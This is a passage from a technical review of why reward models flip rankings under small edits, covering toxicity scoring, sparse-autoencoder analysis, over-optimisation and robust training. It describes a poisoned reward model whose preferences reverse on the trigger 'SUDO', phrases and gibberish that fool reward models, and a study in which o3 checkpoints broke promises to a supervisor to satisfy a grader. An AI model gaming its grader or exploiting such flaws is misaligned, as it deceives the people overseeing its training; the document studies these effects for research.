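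The three models use different scales, so each change is given here as a share of the model's average gap between toxic and non-toxic text. The 410M model averaged 7.10 on non-toxic test comments and −18.63 on toxic ones, a gap of 25.73. Removing the insult raised the score by 25% of that gap. Paraphrasing the polite notice moved its score by 41% of the gap, and reordering the words of the obscene remark moved its score by 64%. For the 70M model, whose gap is 9.99, the paraphrase moved the score by 77% of the gap, while removing the insult had almost no effect.

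Despite these large shifts, the 410M model scored every comment in the paper's table that had no insult or obscenity higher than every comment that had one, before and after the edits. The 70M model put one pair in the wrong order. It gave 1.77 to the comment on the medieval ruler after the researchers had filled it with insults, but 1.39 to the request to stop changing a page after they had removed its only insult.

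Joselowitz and colleagues report that adding toxic words leads to negative rewards. Both of the 70M model's scores stayed positive, but they fell by 14.10 and 10.73, so the model did respond. Staying positive isn't necessarily a fault, since zero has no special meaning for these models either.

These examples are illustrations, not estimates of how often reward models fail. The researchers chose a handful of comments, and the versions with added insults were complete rewrites with abuse in nearly every sentence. The models are also tiny, and the larger one has about one-twentieth as many parameters as a typical open reward model. A recovered model can also go wrong because the policy learned badly or the recovery method missed something. Neither problem would affect a reward model trained directly on preferences.

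The figures for overall accuracy are also hard to reconcile. The main text gives 84% for the 70M model, but according to an appendix, the model recognised 50% of toxic comments and 99.2% of non-toxic ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 75%.

Even so, training with the recovered 70M model reduced the share of toxic outputs on a standard set of prompts from 12.4% to 6.2%, about as much as training with the reference model did (6.7%). A reward model can therefore miss an individual insult and still make a policy less toxic on average. For the larger policy, toxicity fell only from 23.7% to about 22% with either reward model.

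### Using toxic words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who calls a colleague an idiot uses the word, while someone who reports the incident to a manager only mentions it. A good reward model should score the two differently, because explaining what is wrong with a remark often requires describing what it says.

In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, reward models scored single words, with no surrounding text, as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The smallest model gave "blacks" and "pathologist" the same score of −9.25, close to "murderers" at −9.50. So a neutral word for a group or a profession can score nearly as low as a word for violent criminals. These one-word answers can't show whether the model would recognise a mention in a full sentence.

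Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, tested full sentences. They collected 30,899 social media posts, about half of them offensive, and had four language models explain whether and why each post was offensive. Each model wrote three explanations per post:

- a **basic** explanation, based only on the post,
- a **labelled** explanation, for which it also knew whether human annotators considered the post offensive,
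- a **full** explanation, for which it also knew the group and the stereotype that the annotators had identified.

One post is a joke about painting a computer black to make it run faster and finding that it no longer works. According to a basic explanation, the joke reflects a misunderstanding of how computers work and is inoffensive. The full explanation identifies the racist stereotypes behind the joke. ArmoRM scored the basic explanation higher (0.1025) than the full one (0.0052).

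The researchers compared the three kinds of explanation on a larger scale using ArmoRM and URM, another reward model with 8 billion parameters. They also asked people to rank the explanations for 200 posts by how faithfully they explained the post. The results for offensive posts were:

| Comparison | People | ArmoRM | URM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled preferred to basic | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Full preferred to basic | 60% | 34% | 25% |
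| Full preferred to labelled | 59% | 28% | 23% |

People tended to prefer the full explanations, but both reward models gave the others clearly higher scores. LLM judges also rated the full explanation above the basic one in only 18% of cases, averaged over four judges and all posts. They rated the labelled explanation above the basic one in 19%, so a penalty for stereotypes can't be the whole reason. Ties could account for some of these low figures if the judges often gave both explanations the same grade.

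The human preference was weak, which makes the reward models' results look worse than they are. Suppose ArmoRM's choices between full and basic explanations had no connection to which individual explanations people liked. It would then agree with people on

$$0.60 \times 0.34 + 0.40 \times 0.66 = 0.47$$

or 47% of pairs. Always choosing the full explanation would give 60%. Both figures are closer to chance than the contrast between 34% and 60% suggests. The human study was also small, and the researchers discarded many of its ratings because of poor quality.

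### Is offensive language the reason for the low scores?

To look for the cause, Vecchi and colleagues first used automatic classifiers to measure how offensive each explanation was. ArmoRM's scores had a correlation of up to 0.45 with inoffensiveness, and of −0.40 with negative sentiment. URM's results were similar. This fits the idea that the models penalise unpleasant language even in an explanation, but the full explanations differ in other ways too. They may be longer, and some contain forced or mistaken readings of a joke.

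Second, they rewrote some full explanations by hand in vaguer terms. One original said that a joke about an Ethiopian athlete mocked Ethiopians as "thin starving". The rewrite mentioned only stereotypes about nationality and physical appearance, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.078 to 0.122. The score also rose by 0.02 to 0.03 in the other three printed examples.

The paper reports an average increase of 37%, but percentages are misleading here because they depend on how close the first score is to zero. For the joke about the painted computer, the paper reports an increase of 0.028 as more than 1,700%. The rewrites also removed detail and made the text shorter, so they don't isolate the effect of offensive words. Still, the scores rose in all four examples, and the rewrites contained less information about why the post was offensive.

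The researchers then trained a small addition to ArmoRM that reweights its 19 scores. In cross-validation, this version scored the full explanation above the basic one for 87% of offensive posts. This was a large change, but people preferred the full explanation in only 60% of cases. In training, the full explanation counted as better for every offensive post, so the model may score descriptions of stereotypes too highly.

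A cleaner test would use the same offensive word in two responses, one that calls the user an idiot and one that advises the user on what to do after a colleague called them an idiot. Each response would be compared with a version that replaces the word with a neutral one. If the offensive word lowered the score by the same amount in both cases, the model would be reacting to the word and not to how the response uses it.

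### Insults without slurs

Text can also be insulting without containing offensive words, and many of the posts collected by Vecchi and colleagues are of this kind. "Dark Humour is like a job Not everyone gets it" contains no slur, but the annotators recognised a stereotype about race and unemployment. The study measured scores only for explanations of such posts, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would give a low score to a response that made the joke.

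When Joselowitz and colleagues removed the obscene phrase from the remark about "geeks", the remark was still dismissive, but the reference model's score rose from −3.23 to 2.26. That is well above the 1.28 it gave the polite request with a single insult at the end. This is only a hint, because it comes from one sentence and "geeks" is a mild insult that some people use proudly.

The test by Jiang and colleagues is more relevant to chat assistants. In it, reward models sometimes preferred a response with "the hell" inserted. The phrase makes a response rude without using a slur, but it is still a recognisable marker of rudeness, unlike a condescending remark such as "as most people learn at school".

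None of these studies measures how much adding a remark that is insulting only in context lowers a helpful response's score. Such a test would need human ratings of each remark, because people disagree about what counts as condescending. It would also need harmless remarks of the same length for comparison, since adding any sentence can change a score.

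## Why can a few words move a score so far?

Reward models often separate two responses by a small margin, so a small change in score can flip the ranking. Larger changes can happen when an edit involves a surface feature that predicted preference in the training data, a concept that the underlying language model was already biased toward, or a kind of text that was rare in the reward model's training data. These causes overlap, and the evidence for them comes from different models and tests, so nobody can yet say how much each one contributes.

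### Equally good answers with different scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019, a question with several right answers. An early Skywork model gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes (men's singles) | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes (women's doubles) | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes (women's doubles) | −8.2 |
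| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes (men's doubles) | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes (men's doubles) | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won a title together, but their scores differ by 6.5, so the reward model predicts that more than 99% of people would prefer Strýcová as the answer. Farah, who won with Cabal, scored below Sock, who won nothing that year.

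The researchers then tested four reward models on the Ties questions from RewardBench 2. They treated two scores as equal if they differed by at most 10% of that question's score range. The models scored right answers above wrong ones in 93% to 99% of comparisons, but gave equal scores to equally good answers in only 35% to 45% of comparisons. This standard is strict, since only 44% of pairs would meet it if equally good answers were spread evenly over 40% of the range. The researchers also counted all wrong answers as equally bad, although some may be more plausible than others.

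A simple model explains how such uneven scores can coexist with excellent benchmark results. Suppose the score is

$$r(x,y) = s\,u(x,y) + \eta(x,y), \qquad |\eta(x,y)| < \frac{s}{2}$$

where $u$ is the true quality in whole steps, $s$ is the number of points per step, and $\eta$ is everything irrelevant that affects the score. If $s$ is 2, responses of quality 1 score between 1 and 3, and those of quality 0 score between −1 and 1. The model ranks every better response above every worse one, but $\eta$ alone decides the order of equally good responses. A change of wording that moves $\eta$ can then flip the ranking of two equals, which does little harm. Real edits also flip rankings between good and bad responses, so in practice the irrelevant part must sometimes exceed half a step.

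### Surface features that predicted preference

The training loss favours any feature that helps predict which response people chose, such as length or formatting, whether or not it is the reason for their choice. An edit that adds or removes such a feature changes the score even if the content stays the same.

Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately created such a feature. In most of their training pairs, one response followed precise instructions and the other didn't, and both had the same tone. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct, and the preferred one contained hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained reward models on these pairs, then trained policies on the reward models' scores.

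When 20% of pairs favoured hedging, the policy at first gave a casino as the answer to a riddle, but added that it was "possibly a nightclub or a bar". Later in training, it inserted "possibly" almost everywhere, and its accuracy at following instructions fell. Performance also declined somewhat when only 10% of pairs favoured hedging. A minority of the training data was therefore enough to teach a preference for a few words. The researchers planted this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary preference data contains one as strong.

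### Concepts inherited from pretraining

A reward model also starts with associations from the language model it is built on. In their follow-up study, Christian and colleagues scored words for individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and words for relationships, such as "love" and "friends", on 54 versions of questions about the best or worst thing ever. When the question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words already differed in the same way.

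To rule out differences in training, the researchers trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant for the last two-thirds. In further experiments, about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of the gap. But two models from other developers still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

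Replacing one approving word with another could therefore raise a response's score under one reward model and lower it under another. But the study tested only one-word answers, so it doesn't show how often such a replacement would change which of two full responses scores higher.

### Text unlike the training data

Reward models tend to be less accurate on comparisons unlike those they were trained on. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that a reward model built on GPT-J, an old open language model, and trained on HH-RLHF reached 74.6% accuracy on that dataset. Eurus-RM-7B, which was trained on other data, reached only 65.0%, although it ranked in the top ten for chat. Part of this gap may come from the GPT-J model learning the habits of the HH-RLHF annotators, which would help on that dataset without improving the model's preferences.

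*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. How well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons helped explain accuracy beyond what the margins explained. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an upper limit on a reward model's error. The limit grows as a policy's responses become rarer in the reward model's training data, though the error itself need not grow as much.

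Wu and colleagues found that lookalike characters caused large drops in accuracy, plausibly because the text was unfamiliar to the reward models. In a more extreme case, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that optimised nonsense text can score higher than good answers, even with a leading reward model. Fluent paraphrases are much closer to ordinary training data, so unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation for the flips they cause.

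### The preference-instability study

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* proposes that flips happen because reward models rely on features that predict preference in training but change easily when someone rewords the text. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, define instability by comparing the reward model's score $R$ with a true human preference $h$. Let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the chosen and rejected responses, and let a tilde mark the edited version. An edit preserves meaning if the responses keep their substance and people prefer the same response before and after:

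$$h(x,y_c) > h(x,y_r) \quad\text{and}\quad h(\tilde x,\tilde y_c) > h(\tilde x,\tilde y_r)$$

The reward model is unstable on that pair if at least one such edit flips its ranking from right to wrong:

$$R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r) \quad\text{but}\quad R(\tilde x,\tilde y_c) < R(\tilde x,\tilde y_r)$$

The researchers tested two Skywork V2 models, the safety-trained Beaver-7B, and Poisoned-Reward-7B, which other researchers had deliberately corrupted. Besides the searches for paraphrases and stock phrases described earlier, they tested a planted trigger. About 10% of the corrupted model's training examples had taught it to reverse its preferences whenever "SUDO" appeared in the prompt. The table gives the share of initially correct rankings that each kind of edit reversed.

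| Model | Dataset | Correct before edit | Paraphrase | Stock phrases | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | HH-RLHF | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | – |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% | – |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | HH-RLHF | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | – |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% | – |
| Beaver-7B | HH-RLHF | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | – |
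| Beaver-7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% | – |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 92.5% |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | TruthfulQA | 63.6% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 96.9% |

The trigger gives the clearest evidence of a cause, because the researchers know where the association came from. One meaningless word in the prompt reversed more than 90% of correct rankings, even though neither response had changed.

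The high rates on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret. Before any edit, three of the models systematically preferred the answers labelled wrong, ranking far fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Many of the reversals therefore moved a model back towards its usual preference. The labels may partly explain this preference, because language models wrote the losing answers and a program marked them wrong if their wording differed too much from a reference answer.

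### Would readers keep their preference?

The study defines a flip as instability only if people would still prefer the original choice after the edit. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve meaning in its paraphrases, but the paper does not report that human readers checked the edited pairs.

This assumption is doubtful for the stock phrases, because the warning adds a claim about one answer and the praise adds the opposite claim about the other. If someone asks for medical advice and can't judge the two answers, it is sensible for them to pay attention to the warning.

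Preferences in HH-RLHF are also often weak. If 60% of people prefer a response, the true margin is only 0.41, so most people would prefer the other response if the warning and the praise together shifted the margin by more than that.

The assumption is safer for factual questions. One of the paper's examples adds a warning to the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and praise to the wrong date. A reader who knows the answer should still prefer the correct date, though someone who doesn't might reasonably trust the warning.

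Even the paraphrases can change the tone. One response to a user who enjoys getting drunk begins "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", while its paraphrase begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The paraphrase is more flippant, and some people would like it less. Asking people to vote on a sample of the edited pairs would show how many of the flips were errors.

### What is a sparse autoencoder?

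The researchers examined the reward models' internal calculations to find the features behind the flips. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one often responds to several unrelated concepts.

One explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all the numbers, and only a few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. An encoder turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and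 a decoder uses them to rebuild the activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each token with only a few features. A sentence apologising for a late refund might activate one feature for apologies and another for money, while almost all the others stay at zero.

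Training doesn't name the features. *DECODE* (2026) says there are usually between 16,384 and 262,144 of them, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe each feature from the text that activates it. These descriptions can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that reliably identified places in Italy but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

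### An early study of a reward model's features

Kantamneni and colleagues also list a 2024 study by Smith and Brinkmann among the few cases in which sparse autoencoders had helped with a practical task. Smith and Brinkmann examined a GPT-J reward model trained on HH-RLHF and published their work on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They looked for features whose removal changed the model's score most, then wrote short responses to test what those features did.

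Many of the features were superficial. Some lowered the score for web addresses, repeated text or "I don't know", while others raised it for thanks or for telling users they were right. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score. Removing the relevant features usually cancelled only part of an edit's effect, so other features must have contributed.

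The study concerned one old and fairly inaccurate model, and its search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences. Newer reward models may not share these patterns. A more recent paper, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model itself. The model calculates its score directly from the autoencoder's features, so developers can trace how much each one contributes.

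### Can features reveal a flipped ranking?

In the preference-instability study, researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on activations from reward models. For each response, they averaged each feature's strength over all tokens. They then took the absolute difference between the two responses' averages, $|\bar z_c - \bar z_r|$, and trained a small classifier on these differences to tell pairs with flipped rankings from unedited pairs.

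For the Skywork Llama model on HH-RLHF, the classifier recognised paraphrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy. When trained on averaged raw activations instead, it reached 50.9%, about the same as guessing. For stock phrases, the figures were 93.9% and 68.9%. The researchers conclude that flips activate a distinct set of unstable features, which are mixed with other information in the raw activations.

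The classifier may instead have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. On new paraphrases written by Claude, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. It still rated a flipped pair higher than an unedited one in about 90% of comparisons, so it had learned something more general than GPT-4o's style. But it could have been detecting paraphrasing in general rather than the flip, because it compared flipped paraphrases only with unedited text, and never with paraphrases that had left the ranking unchanged.

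The raw activations may also have been at an unfair disadvantage, because averaging them can erase patterns that appear in only a few tokens, whereas the sparse autoencoder processes every token before the averaging. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem on other classification tasks. Classifiers that combined sparse features across tokens beat ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets, but on only 8.7% once the ordinary methods could also learn which tokens to focus on. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple classifiers on raw activations at detecting harmful intent in prompts. The preference-instability study tried several other classifiers on raw activations, which also did badly on paraphrases, but it describes none that learns which tokens matter.

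Accurate classification doesn't prove that the features are real concepts in the model either. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of their sparse autoencoders at random values, and these scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on a standard classification test (0.69 versus 0.72).

It also doesn't prove that the features cause the flips. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared how much each component of two reward models seemed to contribute to the score with how much the score changed when he swapped that component's activations between responses. The correlation was slightly negative for an earlier Skywork model (−0.26) and close to zero for ArmoRM. In the Skywork model, the difference between a good and a bad response reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The classifiers used layer 12 of the V2 model, just over a third of the way through, so they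 may be detecting properties of the text before the model has turned them into a preference.

### Can changing the features repair the ranking?

A better test of cause is to change the features and see whether the correct ranking returns. The researchers tried two repairs that, unlike retraining, don't change the reward model's weights. Feature steering finds the 200 features whose strength increased most after the edits and turns them almost completely off. Residual correction learns a weight for every feature and adds the weighted total to the original score. It is trained to restore the correct ranking of edited pairs while changing the scores of unedited pairs as little as possible.

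These are the results for the Skywork Llama model on HH-RLHF. Without a repair, the two columns would read 0% and 100% by design.

| Edit | Repair | Edited pairs corrected | Unedited pairs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Feature steering | 29.5% | 85.8% |
| Paraphrase | Residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Stock phrases | Feature steering | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| Stock phrases | Residual correction | 81.3% | 96.1% |

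The test sets contained roughly 176 paraphrased pairs and 155 pairs with stock phrases, so the correction rates have margins of error of six to seven points. Residual correction clearly works for stock phrases, and it still corrected 68.7% of the flips caused by new phrases with different vocabulary. Neither repair corrected more than 17.8% of the flips caused by Claude's paraphrases.

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how common flipped pairs are. Suppose it corrects a share $c$ of flipped pairs and breaks a share $b$ of pairs that were already right. If flipped pairs make up a share $s$ of the total, the repair helps overall only if

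$$s > \frac{b}{b+c}$$

For residual correction, $s$ would have to be above about 5% with stock phrases and 23% with paraphrases, and for steering against paraphrases it would have to be above 32%. The calculation leaves out pairs that the model already ranked wrongly, some of which a repair might fix. Residual correction barely changed the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 87.0% without a repair, 87.1% with the paraphrase repair and 86.4% with the stock-phrase repair. Steering against paraphrases lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and by 23.4 points for the Skywork Qwen model.

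The researchers also tested whether it mattered which features they switched off. In the corrupted model, steering the selected features corrected 95.1% of the flips caused by the trigger, while steering 200 random features corrected 14.1%. The figures were 50.4% and 27.0% for stock phrases, and 35.4% and 34.8% for paraphrases, where the selected features did no better than random ones. The study gives good evidence that specific features drive the flips caused by a planted trigger, and weaker evidence for stock phrases, but it doesn't identify what makes a paraphrase flip a ranking.

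## Does training on unstable scores do harm, and can better training steady them?

Training on unstable scores can do harm, because best-of-n sampling and RLHF favour responses that the reward model scores too highly, even when such responses are rare. Several training methods make scores steadier, and LLM judges slightly prefer responses from policies trained with the steadier reward models. The main risk is that a reward model trained to ignore small edits will also ignore some that matter.

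### Why selection finds rare errors

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses score far higher than they deserve, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the reward model favours. Someone who reads 20 random responses has an 82% chance of seeing none of these. The chance that best-of-64 sampling includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$$

An overrated response wins only if it outscores every other response in the draw. If the other scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 64 is usually about 2.3 standard deviations above average. With a bonus of three standard deviations, overrated responses would win more than a third of draws, although they make up only 1% of what the policy writes.

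Training a policy has a similar effect, because RLHF favours responses in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ allows more drift from the starting model. If 1% of responses score 1.5 too high and all the others score the same, the share of overrated responses after training is

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{1.5/\beta}}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^{1.5/\beta}}$$

This is 17% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 80% when $\beta$ is 0.25. A 1% error rate on random text is therefore little reassurance about a reward model that will guide training.

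### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how such errors affect quality. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This is known as over-optimisation.

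For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}, \qquad D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the responses from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each proxy. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and beyond $d = a/b$ the selected responses are worse than unselected ones. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores.

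Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any gain in score that reflects better quality is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. Noise of this kind makes selection less efficient but never makes the result worse, so if rewording moved scores up and down at random, it would mainly make selection less efficient. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses that are unlike the proxy's training data. A phrase that reliably raises the score of bad responses would be more harmful than random noise, because a policy can learn to use it.

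*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More preference data raises the limit on safe optimisation, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed. If a policy may drift by at most $K$, measured as $D_{KL}$, and the data contain $M$ comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

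$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot raise the limit, but it can still lead to over-optimisation. Even if $p$ were 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the second limit by only 37%.

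The researchers also ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. The returns clearly diminished, but the exact curve is uncertain because plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy.

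Neither gold-model study accounts for differences between the gold model and real people, or isolates the effect of small edits. The experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues provides more direct evidence, since a planted preference for hedging words spread through a policy's responses.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Recent work suggests that reinforcement learning can push models in this direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs, including a reward model, although this study mostly concerned an automated code grader.

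The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

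| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The invented documents needed to include the leadership's preference because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might treat it as everyone's. On 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also tended to match the grader's style preferences more closely, such as which quotation marks to use.

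Training a model to exploit flawed tests had a similar effect. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, by 33 points on average, and that of a version with this training by 86 points.

The results apply to a narrow set of tasks, mostly in coding, and the o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. The study also didn't test whether policies exploit a reward model's reactions to small edits. But a reward-seeking policy might not need trial and error to find such errors. If it learned that a certain phrase raises the score, it could use the phrase deliberately, and the error would then spread faster than the calculations above suggest.

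### Penalising score gaps between paraphrases

Instead of repairing a finished reward model, developers can train a steadier one from the start. Wu and colleagues, who created reWordBench, did this by penalising any difference between a response's score and the score of its paraphrase. For a response $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

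The first term makes the score match the rating, and the second penalises the squared gap. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10, trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings, and used Llama 3 70B to write the paraphrases.

For comparison, they trained another model that simply treated each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating. That also discourages gaps, but much more weakly. If $\bar r$ is the average of the two scores, the loss for the pair is

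$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde y)-s\big)^2 = 2\,(\bar r - s)^2 + \tfrac12\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The gap term has a quarter of the rating term's weight, whereas in the new method it has ten times the weight. The table gives accuracy before and after the reWordBench edits, with the drop in brackets.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Penalty on the gap |
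|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% (15.3) | 93.0% → 80.8% (12.2) | 90.5% → 82.6% (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% (16.6) | 67.5% → 54.6% (12.9) | 66.4% → 57.7% (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% (9.2) | 79.8% → 72.6% (7.2) | 78.9% → 73.1% (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% (20.7) | 85.2% → 67.0% (18.2) | 84.9% → 69.1% (15.8) |

The penalty reduced the drop in every row and raised accuracy on edited text in every row except safety. The smaller drop for safety is misleading because the new model was less accurate both before and after the edits. Wu and colleagues suggest the cause is a lack of explicit safety examples in HelpSteer2. That can't be a complete explanation, since the dataset has no explicit coding or maths examples either, yet accuracy on edited reasoning pairs improved.

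On Chat Hard, the drop from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop from all other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9. For reasoning, paraphrasing did slightly more damage than before. The training therefore made the model steadier under edits it had never trained on, but not reliably steadier under paraphrasing.

The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned policies on responses chosen this way. An LLM judge preferred the results from the steadier model in up to 59% of comparisons, and controlling for length didn't noticeably change the outcome. The judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the paraphrases, so the steadier reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences.

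### Why training needs both kinds of pair

The rating term stops a reward model from avoiding the penalty by giving every response the same score. But the penalty still makes the score depend less on anything that paraphrasing tends to change, including things that matter.

Suppose a score depends on a single feature, which is 1 if the advice is safe and −1 if it's dangerous. Let $w_0$ be the weight that best predicts the ratings without a penalty, and $v$ the average squared change in the feature when the response is paraphrased. Minimising the full loss gives the weight

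$$w = \frac{w_0}{1 + \alpha v}$$

If the paraphrasing model accidentally reverses the advice in 5% of cases, the feature changes by 2 in those cases, so $v$ is $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$. With $\alpha$ at 10, the feature keeps a third of its weight. A stylistic feature that paraphrasing reverses half the time would keep about 5%, and the penalty is meant to shrink features like that. This toy model suggests how the penalty could reduce accuracy on safety pairs, although nobody has shown that this happened here.

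One solution is to add training pairs in which a small edit should change the score. Shen and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar prompts that need different answers improved accuracy more than training on synonyms did. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes Crome, a Google DeepMind method that combines both kinds of training. Crome distinguishes "causal" qualities, which should determine the reward, such as accuracy and relevance, from incidental features such as length.

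To teach the reward model to respond to quality, Crome uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify the qualities that matter for each question and rewrite answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach it to ignore incidental features, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as equally good. For example, a clear explanation of how to bake bread and a confusing one are equally useless to someone who asked about income tax. These pairs don't require a list of incidental features or any rewriting, so a bad paraphrase can't introduce errors into them.

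If $m$ is the margin between the two answers in a pair, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(m)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second is smallest when tied answers have equal scores, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, controls its weight. (The paper prints the second part with the opposite sign, which would push tied answers apart.)

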